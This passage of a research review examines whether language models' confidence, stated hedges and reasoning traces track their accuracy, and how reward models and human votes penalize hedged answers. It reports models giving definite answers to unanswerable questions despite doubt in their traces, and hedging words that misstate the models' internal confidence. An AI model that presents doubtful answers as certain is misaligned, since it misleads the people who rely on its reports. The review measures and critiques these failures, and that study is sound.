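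Welch and colleagues tested models that answer questions about images. They scored how well confidence ranks the answers. A score of 1 means that discarding the least confident answers first removes all the errors before any correct answers, and 0 means it does no better than discarding at random. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on visual mathematics problems.

| Version | Accuracy (one answer) | Ranking by answer's token probability | Ranking by agreement among ten samples |
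|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 63.6% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Prompted to reason | 70.4% | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.01 | 0.77 |

The model trained to reason was the most accurate, but its token probabilities were almost useless for finding its errors. Reasoning made agreement more useful on this test and two others, but less useful on a test of identifying pet breeds, where it also made the model slightly less accurate.

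To test the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 traces that mentioned the final answer, masked every mention, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. On these questions, the ranking score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Masking the mentions raised it to 0.48, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is strong evidence that mentions of the answer cause most of the drop, at least on these general-knowledge questions about images.

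Similar conditioning seems likely in text-only models. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5's token uncertainty on school arithmetic falls over the course of both right and wrong traces. But the two average curves differ in places, and the pattern of uncertainty over a whole trace strongly predicts whether the answer is right. So even if the token probabilities of the final answer are uninformative, those from the trace can help predict whether it is correct.

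### Where in a trace confidence is informative

Which part of a trace is most informative depends on how the model learned to reason. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on the same mathematics problems. One was fine-tuned on a stronger model's correct traces, and another was trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The third was trained by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own traces and learns to match the stronger model's token probabilities along them.

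In the fine-tuned version, correct traces had higher token confidence than wrong ones over most of their length. After reinforcement learning, correct and wrong traces had almost the same confidence at the start and diverged later. With distillation, early confidence helped distinguish correct traces from wrong ones, but toward the end wrong traces became more confident than correct ones.

These patterns matter if a developer samples many traces and uses only the most confident ones. Taking a majority vote among the most confident 10% of answers, rather than all of them, raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% after reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 58.5% to 53.5% in the distilled version and from 59.8% to 54.4% in the fine-tuned one. When confidence was measured over only the first 60% of each trace, the distilled version's accuracy fell slightly less, to 55.0%.

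Confidence measured during reasoning can be useful, but a rule that works for one model may backfire on another. The evidence for the exact positions is limited because the experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model, and the researchers chose the positions using AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems that was also one of their four tests.

### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

Stated confidence often improves when a model reasons first. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The models answered each question, reasoned about their confidence in the answer and chose one of ten confidence levels. The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

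Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right less often than its counterpart (57% against 64%), but it had a lower calibration error (ECE of 0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

Yoon and colleagues also cut traces off at different points and asked the models for an answer and a confidence level. Calibration gradually improved over the course of the trace in reasoning models, but not in non-reasoning models. Removing passages where the model explored alternatives or revised its work made calibration significantly worse, which suggests that the reasoning itself improves calibration.

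Two details make the total of 33 less reliable. Some of the reasoning models rarely reasoned about their confidence even though the prompt told them to, so the researchers forced them to include that step. The paper also reports identical results for QwQ and the reasoning mode of Qwen3 on every set of questions. This is probably a copying error, and it could affect up to six comparisons.

The benefit is less consistent on difficult factual questions. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested two 32-billion-parameter models that Yoon and colleagues had also compared, Qwen2.5 and a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. On competition mathematics, the reasoning version had a much lower ECE (0.240 against 0.752) and a higher AUROC (0.813 against 0.695). On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, its ECE was higher (0.702 against 0.623). Yoon and colleagues had found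 that its ECE was lower on easier trivia (0.042 against 0.129).

The likely reason is that reasoning can check a calculation but can't supply a missing fact. Both models got fewer than 8% of the SimpleQA questions right. The reasoning version also tried to answer many more questions, replying "I don't know" 76 times over two sets of factual questions, compared with 2,492 times for the other model. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only for questions the model tried to answer, so the two models' ECE figures cover different questions.

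Training a model to answer correctly isn't enough to make its stated confidence reliable. Zeng and colleagues found that further reinforcement learning usually reduced expected calibration error (ECE), but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models remained miscalibrated when training rewarded only correctness.

### Does doubt in the trace reach the answer?

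The most direct evidence comes from questions that have no definite answer, where a confident reply is a clear mistake. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 such questions, including some with missing information or false premises. It counts a response as an abstention if it declines to give a definite answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or pointing out the problem. On average, two reasoning models abstained 24% less than their non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning models often gave definite final answers even when their traces expressed uncertainty.

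*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined this failure more closely in five open reasoning models. The researchers gave the models mathematics problems that had been made unsolvable, for instance by removing a necessary fact, and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. In the main test, the models did so for only 17% to 54% of these problems.

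The researchers then interrupted traces that had led to an invented answer or had run out of space, and asked for an immediate answer. The models could correctly answer "I don't know" in more than half of the traces that had run out of space and in a notable share of those that had led to invented answers. By the end of the trace, probes on the activations could also distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy for most models.

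This suggests that the models often had the information needed to abstain but didn't use it. Interrupting the models may overstate how often this happens, because a long trace offers many chances to produce the right reply. The researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, which gives away that it is. Their remedy provides better evidence. It monitors the model's activations and steers the model toward abstaining when they suggest that a problem is unsolvable. This raised the rate of correct abstentions to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. At least part of the uncertainty lost before the final answer can therefore be recovered.

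No one seems to have published a measurement of how often doubts in the trace reappear in the final answer for ordinary questions. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong final answers contained no hedge, but this doesn't show whether the traces contained any doubt. A proper measurement would also have to separate doubts that the model resolved from those it simply dropped. If the model considers 1932 as an answer in the trace and then finds a good reason to reject it, leaving 1932 out of the final answer loses nothing important.

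### Hidden and condensed traces

Many users never see the full trace because some companies hide it or show only a summary. Pandey and colleagues had full traces from four open models but only summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hedges were absent from 35.4% of the summaries and 17.7% of the full traces. The ratio of hedges to checks was also slightly less useful for finding errors when calculated from summaries (average AUROC 0.73) than from full traces (0.77).

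Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference in hedges to condensing, but it could also come from differences between the models, because none of them provided both a full trace and a summary. The share of summaries without hedges ranged from 0.9% for Gemini to 53.3% for Claude. A direct test would compare each full trace with its own summary, but only the companies have both for these closed models.

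## Whether hedging words track the model's own confidence

A final answer can express doubt in words such as "probably" or "I think", whatever happened in the trace. These words inform a reader only if the model uses them when it is less sure. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed a way to test this that doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

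### Comparing the wording with repeated answers

The test asks the model the same question $k$ more times and counts how many of the new answers $A_i$ contradict the original claim $A$. The model's confidence in the claim is one minus the share that do:

$$\mathrm{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to a claim after seeing only the text. An answer's faithfulness score is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence across its claims. Gani and colleagues later applied the same formula to reasoning steps.

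Suppose a model says a bridge opened in 1931, and ten further samples give 1931 six times, 1932 three times and 1934 once. Four of the ten contradict the answer, so the confidence is 0.6. The table shows scores for four possible replies, with the confidence people typically read into each hedge.

| Reply | Confidence | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
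| The bridge probably opened in 1931. | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| I doubt it, but perhaps the bridge opened in 1931. | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The bridge opened in the early 1930s. | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Too much hedging lowers the score as much as too little. The last reply needs no hedge because none of the ten samples contradicts it. The actual opening date doesn't affect any of the scores.

Yona and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models in 2024, with 20 samples per question. Given an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, even on the obscure questions in PopQA, where the most confident model averaged only about 0.8. When told to hedge if uncertain, they often hedged answers they were sure of and stated doubtful ones plainly. Telling them to give less specific answers when unsure made almost no difference.

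### What a score of 0.5 means

A simple average of these scores would favor models that are usually confident, because a model that always sounds certain would get a score equal to its average confidence. The 2024 paper therefore sorts answers into ten levels of confidence and gives each level equal weight, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. The five models scored 0.52 to 0.57 with the ordinary prompt, and the best result with a hedging prompt was 0.70. Yona and colleagues put current models at 0.5 to 0.7 in their 2026 paper on hallucinations.

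Both papers treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. That is correct for a model that always sounds certain, but not in general. If every answer has the same decisiveness $d$, the score is

$$1 - \int_0^1 |d - v|\,dv = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2},$$

which is 0.5 for $d = 1$, 0.71 for $d = 0.7$ and 0.75 for $d = 0.5$. A model that put "probably" in front of every answer would score about 0.71, higher than nearly all the published results, and its hedges would carry no information. A score near 0.5 is therefore bad news, but a score of 0.7 doesn't show that the hedges track anything. That takes a comparison of individual answers, and the 2024 paper found only a weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence even in two of its best cases.

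### What a model means by "probably"

These scores depend on how people interpret a model's hedges. But a model might use hedges consistently in its own way. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident, the word would mislead readers, but a developer could translate it back to 90%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether hedges can be translated this way.

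Their measure, marker internal confidence, is the model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses a given hedge $E$ on a given dataset:

$$\mathrm{MIC}_E = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \,\ni\, E} \mathrm{conf}(s),$$

where $S$ is the number of those sentences. Say a model writes "probably" in three answers about history, with confidence of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The value of "probably" is then 0.80. In three answers about sport, the confidence is 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45, so the value there is 0.55. A developer who had learned the word's meaning from the history answers would overestimate the model's confidence about sport by 25 points on average.

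Liu and Cohan applied this to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets ranging from trivia to school science and logic. They prompted the models to hedge precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence, and estimated each model's confidence in each sentence from 20 further samples. The table shows some of the values for Qwen3-32B.

| Hedge | SimpleQA (obscure facts) | PopQA (obscure facts) | SciQ (school science) |
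|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The dataset predicts the model's confidence better than the hedging word does. The model's confidence is much higher when it writes "possibly" in a science answer than when it writes "probably" in an answer about an obscure fact. In one science answer, the model wrote that the gas in fizzy drinks was "likely" carbon dioxide, although its repeated answers agreed completely.

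Several tests measure how stable these values are. One uses a hedge's value to predict the model's confidence in new answers, from the same dataset or a different one, and reports the average error. Another measures the spread of the hedges' values within a dataset, as their standard deviation divided by their mean. A third correlates the order of the hedges in one dataset with their order in another, where 1 means an identical order. This third test counts "no hedge" as a hedge, so the last column repeats it without the unhedged sentences.

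| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Spread | Order | Order, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

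A translation table works fairly well on the kind of question it came from, and worse elsewhere. Across the 13 models, the median correlation between tasks in the order of the hedges is 0.77 when unhedged sentences are included, but only 0.39 when they are left out. So most of what carries over between tasks is whether the model hedged at all. Even that can mislead, since in GPT-5's answers to science questions, average confidence was lower in sentences without a hedge (0.74) than in sentences with "most likely" (0.81).

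Larger models did not always have lower error. In the Qwen3 family, the error on other datasets fell from 0.26 for the smallest model to 0.13 for the largest, but GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano both had an error of 0.26.

One explanation is that models choose hedges with little regard for their confidence in the particular answer. The average confidence behind each hedge would then follow the average for the dataset, high on easy questions and low on hard ones. The data partly fit this explanation, since in seven of the 13 models the correlation between the average confidence behind hedges and accuracy across datasets was above 0.6.

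The prompt may exaggerate the problem, because its instruction to give "only your hedged answer" encouraged models to hedge even when they were sure. Models might hedge more selectively when they aren't told to hedge. Hedges also have little reason to vary on easy datasets, where models have high confidence in nearly all their answers. Liu and Cohan reply that confidence generally ran from 0 to 1 within each task, but a few unusual answers are enough to produce that range.

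### What prompting can repair

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured how much the faithfulness score improves with better prompts. Averaged over ten datasets, the 16 models scored between 0.36 and 0.54 without a request to hedge, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each dataset. The exact wording of the request mattered little.

The MetaFaith method has another model write a more elaborate system prompt. The best version describes the target model as highly aware of its own certainty and gives examples of hedges. To see which part helped, Liu and colleagues also tested prompts with the examples alone. The table shows results on PopQA. It gives a range where prompts written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced different averages.

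| Model | Simple request | With example hedges | With examples and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The examples account for at least half of the gain in every model. The method largely preserved accuracy, and human judges preferred its answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

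But none of these scores exceeds 0.75, which a model could get by sounding 50% sure of everything. The scores might have improved because the models hedged more overall, not because they got better at choosing which answers to hedge. Liu and Cohan's results suggest this. They tried a similar self-awareness prompt on four models, and the spread of the hedges' values shrank in all four, from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama-3.1-8B. People read common hedges as anything from almost 0% to almost 100%, so the values should have spread out if the prompt had brought the models' usage closer to that of human readers. The two studies used different datasets and prompts, so this isn't conclusive. Prompting clearly gets models to hedge, but there is little evidence that it makes them hedge the answers they are less confident in.

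Methods that match confidence to accuracy don't reliably make hedging more faithful either. In *MetaFaith*, temperature scaling raised the faithfulness score in 8 of 16 tests and lowered it in 5. Two other methods scored between 0.10 and 0.29, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that such methods harm faithfulness. These scores are suspiciously low, because a score below about 0.2 is impossible if answers occur at all ten levels of confidence. When a model's confidence is 0.5, for example, its wording can be off by at most 0.5. Some levels were probably missing from these tests. Later work has instead tried fine-tuning models to hedge faithfully.

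### What people mean by "likely"

Even a model that knew its own confidence perfectly would have to express it in words that people read differently. In a survey by the computer scientist Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, which Liu and Cohan reproduce, the median respondent took both "likely" and "probably" to mean 70%. The middle half of the responses ranged from 65% to 75% for "likely", from 65% to 85% for "we believe" and from 5% to 22% for "improbable".

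Researchers usually have a language model rate decisiveness, and these ratings match the survey's averages well. Liu and Cohan's judge gave "likely" an average of 0.71. Ratings of individual answers are less reliable. In *MetaFaith*, the chosen judge's ratings correlated at 0.67 with the human averages, while the scoring method from the 2024 paper reached only 0.21. Poor measurement may therefore explain some of the weak relation the 2024 paper found between wording and confidence.

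Tao, Yeh and colleagues built a much larger collection of human ratings for *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). Four models wrote answers at five levels of confidence, and online workers rated 10,000 of them from 0 to 100, with five ratings each. The researchers kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average that reliable workers gave for that level. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and 1,622 answers still had at least three ratings. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, such as a 100 for a refusal to answer, but the filter also removed real disagreement, so the collection is better evidence of a hedge's typical meaning than of how widely readings vary. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) keeps the variation by representing a hedge as a probability distribution instead of a single number.

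Tao and colleagues used their ratings to train a small program that converts hedges into numbers. Its typical error was about 7 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using the 2024 scoring method, although the program had an advantage because it learned from ratings that had passed the same filter. They then tested how well hedges separate right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-5 mini with a hedging prompt, the AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.81, the same as for stated numbers. On PopQA it was 0.67 for hedges and 0.79 for numbers, so the hedges lost information that the model could express as a number.

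The difficulty could lie in turning a number into a word, or in getting the number from the model's internal state. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the conversion to words separately. They gave nine models 100 simulated estimates of a risk, such as the chance of a flood, and asked them to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. The score, from 0 to 1, is higher when a model uses stronger phrases for higher values and uses the whole scale.

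GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and the next best model scored 0.78. On average, GPT-5.4's phrases were within 8 points of experts' readings. For certainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 and no model exceeded 0.40. Stating the exact likelihood and a measure of certainty in the prompt didn't help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues concluded that the problem lies in the choice of words.

That conclusion fits the smaller models better than GPT-5.4, which can put a likelihood into words when the prompt supplies the data. The certainty task was also somewhat artificial. For a risk near 50%, the simulated estimates had a standard deviation of about 7 points in the least certain case and 1.6 in the most certain, so it was reasonable to avoid "completely uncertain". When the researchers scored certainty by the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. If GPT-5.4 hedges its own answers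 poorly, the more likely cause is that it doesn't use its internal confidence to choose the words.

### Faithful wording and the truth

Even well-chosen hedging words can convey only the confidence a model has. Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that models may lack the information to separate all their true answers from their false ones, so that no way of reporting confidence could remove every error. In their simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors from 25% to 5% also removed 52% of the model's right answers.

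That 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. The model answers 41 out of 100 questions, and about 12% of those answers are wrong. To get the error rate among the answers it gives down to 5% with the same simulated scores, the model would have to withhold about 97% of its right answers.

One proposal is for models to hedge doubtful answers instead of withholding them. If a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers and 60 are right, refusing to answer loses 60 correct answers. Hedging keeps them and warns the reader that any of the 100 could be wrong. The hedge has to match the model's own confidence, not whether the answer is correct, so the proposal's proponents consider it achievable even if models never learn to detect all their errors.

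Whether the model lacked the missing information is less certain. An AUROC measures what a particular method extracts, and Gekhman and colleagues extracted more with probes than with token probabilities. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that better probes may help but doubt that models represent the truth of every obscure fact.

A more serious objection is that a faithful answer can still mislead. Suppose a model gives the same answer in all ten samples to each of 100 questions, and 75 of the answers are right. If it states all 100 plainly, it earns a perfect faithfulness score, but a reader who trusts it comes to believe 25 falsehoods. Yona and colleagues accept that these "honest mistakes" would remain. But they interpret a confident statement as a sign that the model would probably repeat its answer, while they define decisiveness as the probability that a reader gives to the claim being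 *true*. The two interpretations agree only if the model's confidence is calibrated, and Huang and colleagues found that post-trained models often repeat the same false name.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to make faithfulness the only goal. A developer could reduce the harm by measuring how often answers with full agreement are right, and having the model say "very likely" if the figure is 75%. The faithfulness score for those answers would fall from 1 to about 0.75, but readers would know better how far to trust them, even though they still couldn't tell which quarter of the answers were wrong.

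## How raters and reward models score a hedge

One possible reason models hedge so poorly is that their training penalizes hedges. In RLHF, a reward model that penalized "I'm not sure" would discourage the phrase even where the doubt is justified. Experiments clearly show that reward models penalize hedges. The usual explanation is that they learn the penalty from people, who dislike hedged answers, but the evidence for that dislike is much weaker.

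### How a sound scorer would rank four answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five open reward models by adding a hedge to right and wrong answers. Suppose the bridge opened in 1931. A scorer that can answer the question should rank these replies in the following order:

1. The answer is 1931.
2. I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 1931.
3. I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 1932.
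4. The answer is 1932.

With $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $U$ for added uncertainty, the reward $r$ should satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I).$$

A scorer with this order can favor hedged answers when the model is unsure and plain answers otherwise. Suppose a plain right answer scores 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, a hedged wrong answer 0.3 and a plain wrong answer 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right then averages $p$ by answering plainly and $0.3 + 0.5p$ by hedging, so hedging scores higher when $p$ is below 0.6. If the scores of the two wrong answers are swapped, plain answers average $0.3 + 0.7p$ and hedged ones $0.8p$, so plain answers score higher however unsure the model is.

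### Five reward models

Fein and colleagues used four question sets covering school mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and academic subjects. Four of the five reward models were near the top of RewardBench2, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better answer a higher score. The fifth, DeBERTa, dates from 2023. The table gives averages over the four sets before and after a correction described below, all calculated from the paper's figures.

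| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer | Penalty for hedging the right answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% → 46% | 40% → 49% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% → 60% | 28% → 60% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% → 64% | 53% → 74% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% → 70% | 52% → 75% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
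| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% → 60% | 46% → 72% | 27.1 → 0.8 |

Before the correction, the five models usually scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one, reversing the last step of the ranking. This held in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

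The last column shows how much less often a right answer beat a wrong one when it was hedged. The average penalty was 22.6 percentage points, which the paper's text calls a percentage but its results table shows is a difference in points. Adding the penalties back to the scores in the third column gives an average accuracy of about 66% for plain right answers and 44% for hedged ones, so hedged right answers won about a third less often. In three of the models, a plain wrong answer beat a hedged right one more than half the time.

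DeBERTa picked the correct answer only about half the time even when it was unhedged, which is no better than guessing. It had little accuracy to lose to hedging, so its small penalty doesn't show that it scores hedged answers fairly.

The experiment isolates the effect of the hedge well, because the answer stays the same. But it tests only one phrase, a strong hedge. In a user study in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people were willing to rely on an answer that began "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" 8% of the time, compared with 44% for "I think it's". Reward models might penalize a mild hedge less. The experiment's answers were also single short sentences, while reward models mostly score longer replies.

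### Removing the hedging direction

The correction changes the reward model's activations and needs no retraining. Fein and colleagues ran hedged and plain versions of the same answers through the reward model and recorded the activations at the last token, just before the model computes its score. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ for hedging. They then removed the part of each new answer's activations $h$ that lies along this direction:

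$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component. In a toy reward model with only two activations, suppose the first represents hedging and the score is the second minus twice the first. A plain answer with activations (0, 3) scores 3, and its hedged version with activations (2, 3) scores −1. The projection sets the first activation to zero in both, so both score 3. In a real model, a hedge also affects other directions, so the two scores don't become identical.

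The correction almost eliminated the penalty for hedging a right answer, as the table shows. It also made the scores depend more sensibly on whether the reward model ranked the plain answers correctly. On questions where it did, the plain right answer still beat its hedged version 59% to 72% of the time, depending on the model, compared with only 33% to 48% on questions where it didn't. Before the correction, four of the five models had favored the plain version by a wide margin in both cases.

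Fein and colleagues built and tested the correction with the same sentence template, so its success there is unsurprising. They also applied it to the ordinary replies in RewardBench2. When the original and corrected models chose different replies, GPT-5.1 rated the corrected model's choices as expressing significantly more uncertainty. So the direction isn't specific to one phrase, although this doesn't show that the extra uncertainty was justified. Accuracy on RewardBench2 changed by at most 0.6 percentage points in the four newer models and fell from 26.4% to 24.2% in DeBERTa.

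A second experiment shows that removing a direction can also destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the right answers and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. A good reward model should favor higher labels on questions it can answer. Before any removal, the correlation between the favored label and the reward model's correctness was 0.35 at best. Removing the directions for the three labels raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B and from 0.27 to 0.10 in AllenAI-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength ($\alpha = 0.5$) did not lower the correlation in either Llama-based model and raised AllenAI's to 0.33. In these two models, the directions apparently carried information about correctness along with the bias.

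### Early evidence that raters dislike hedges

*Relying on the Unreliable* first traced the bias to human raters in 2024. It tested the same DeBERTa reward model on questions about capital cities, with replies that consisted only of openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings with strengtheners 0.82 and openings with hedges −1.86. Because the replies contained no answers, these scores don't show how the reward model weighs a hedge against the correctness of an answer. The scores also don't fully match how people read the phrases, since participants in the user study relied on plain and strengthened openings about equally often.

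The paper then examined four datasets used to train that reward model, which pair each chosen text with a rejected one. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% and 2.95%, respectively. *Relying on the Unreliable* concludes that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favor of certainty.

The second half of that conclusion is well supported, because strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts. The bias against hedges is small. Half of all the texts were chosen, compared with about 47% of the hedged texts and 48% of those with strengtheners. Raters favored plain text over either kind by about 9%. The evidence that they dislike hedges more than strengtheners therefore comes mainly from direct comparisons between the two, in which they chose the hedged text 8% less often. One of the four datasets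 is synthetic, so some of these choices may not be human.

The models showed a clearer shift. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models produced more hedges than strengtheners, and the versions trained with RLHF did the opposite. Across nine publicly available assistants, mostly prompted to express their certainty, 20% of responses contained strengtheners and 14% contained hedges. These results are consistent with a reward model that penalizes hedges, but other parts of post-training could have the same effect.

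### What votes on real conversations reward

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, provide more recent evidence about people. They analyzed 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which answer showed more of each of 40 traits, or whether the trait didn't apply. The researchers then compared these labels with the votes, using a measure they call strength:

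$$\text{strength} = (2a - 1) \times \text{relevance},$$

where relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait, and $a$ is how often the vote goes to that answer. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the trait doesn't help to predict the vote.

Admitting limitations or uncertainty had a strength of −0.05, and answering more confidently had a strength of +0.10. Of the 40 traits, only concision (−0.09) and an avoidant tone (−0.07) were discouraged more than admitting uncertainty, which tied with refusing to answer. Confidence was among the five most encouraged traits, although structured formatting (+0.17) and length (+0.16) were encouraged more strongly.

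These are small effects. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 pairs, one answer admits more uncertainty than the other, and that this answer wins 75 of those votes and loses 125. Then $a$ is 0.375, relevance is 0.2 and strength is −0.05. If the answers differed in all 1,000 pairs, 475 wins and 525 losses would give the same strength. In both cases, the more uncertain answer loses 50 more votes than it wins. A strength of −0.05 could therefore reflect either a strong dislike of hedges that affects few votes or a weak one that affects many.

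Other datasets show a similar preference for confidence, but give less detail about hedges. In PRISM, which has about 8,000 conversations on controversial topics, raters favored confident answers much as Arena voters did, and also favored politer and less casual language. In MultiPref, experts, other raters and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same 10,000 pairs. They mostly favored the same traits, but experts had the weakest preferences and GPT-4 Turbo the strongest. Confidence and uncertainty were not among the five traits on which the three differed most, so the strength of their preferences on those two traits differed by at most about 0.06.

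### Why the votes don't prove a dislike of hedges

Hedged answers may lose because they are worse. If a model hedges more on questions it can't answer, its hedged answers will contain more mistakes, and a voter who notices the mistakes will choose the other answer regardless of wording. Findeis and colleagues found that answers labeled more confident also tended to be labeled factually correct, longer and better structured. They caution that the labeling model's own biases may exaggerate these links.

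Some answers in the uncertainty category may also be close to refusals, because the label covers admissions of limitations as well as doubt about a claim. "I can't access current information" and "The bridge probably opened in 1931" could both count, but the first may leave the user without an answer.

The confidence labels are less reliable than most. Two of the researchers labeled 101 pairs by hand, and when both thought confidence was relevant, they agreed on the more confident answer 67% of the time, compared with an average of 88% across all ten traits they checked. The labels also depend on which model assigns them. In a separate comparison with GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 was rated less confident when Gemini did the labeling (−0.12) but much more confident when Claude Haiku 4.5 did (+0.44). The labels for admitting uncertainty were more stable, varying by at most 0.18 in that comparison.

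Findeis and colleagues note that even a reliable correlation wouldn't show what voters intended. A better test would show people two versions of the same answer, one with a hedge and one without, and ask which they prefer. It should include wrong answers, and some participants should learn which ones are wrong before they choose, because people who don't know an answer is wrong have little reason to value its hedge.

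### How a slight preference can become a consistent penalty

The small effect in human choices may seem hard to reconcile with the reward models' behavior. On questions they could answer, the three Skywork models scored the plain right answer above its hedged version 97% to 99% of the time. But a reward model can turn a slight human preference into a nearly universal one without exaggerating it. The usual training method assumes that people choose answer 1 over answer 2 with probability

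$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

If people chose the plain version of an answer 53% of the time, the reward gap that fits their choices would be $\ln(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$. A reward model that had learned this gap would score the plain version higher in every otherwise identical pair.

A plain wrong answer beats a hedged right one only when the penalty for hedging is larger than the reward for being correct. The average loss of 22.6 points shows that this happens often. Either the penalty is larger than the human data would justify, or these reward models add very little reward for correctness on many questions. We can't tell which from win rates alone, because they don't measure the size of the reward gaps.

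Reward models seem to overvalue other features of writing. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. On average, these features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The study didn't test hedging, so it shows only that reward models could misjudge hedges in a similar way.

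### Why vagueness isn't hedging

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that their four reward models favored the vaguer answer about 61% of the time. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in more than half of the comparisons. The preference for vague answers seems to contradict the idea that reward models penalize hedges.

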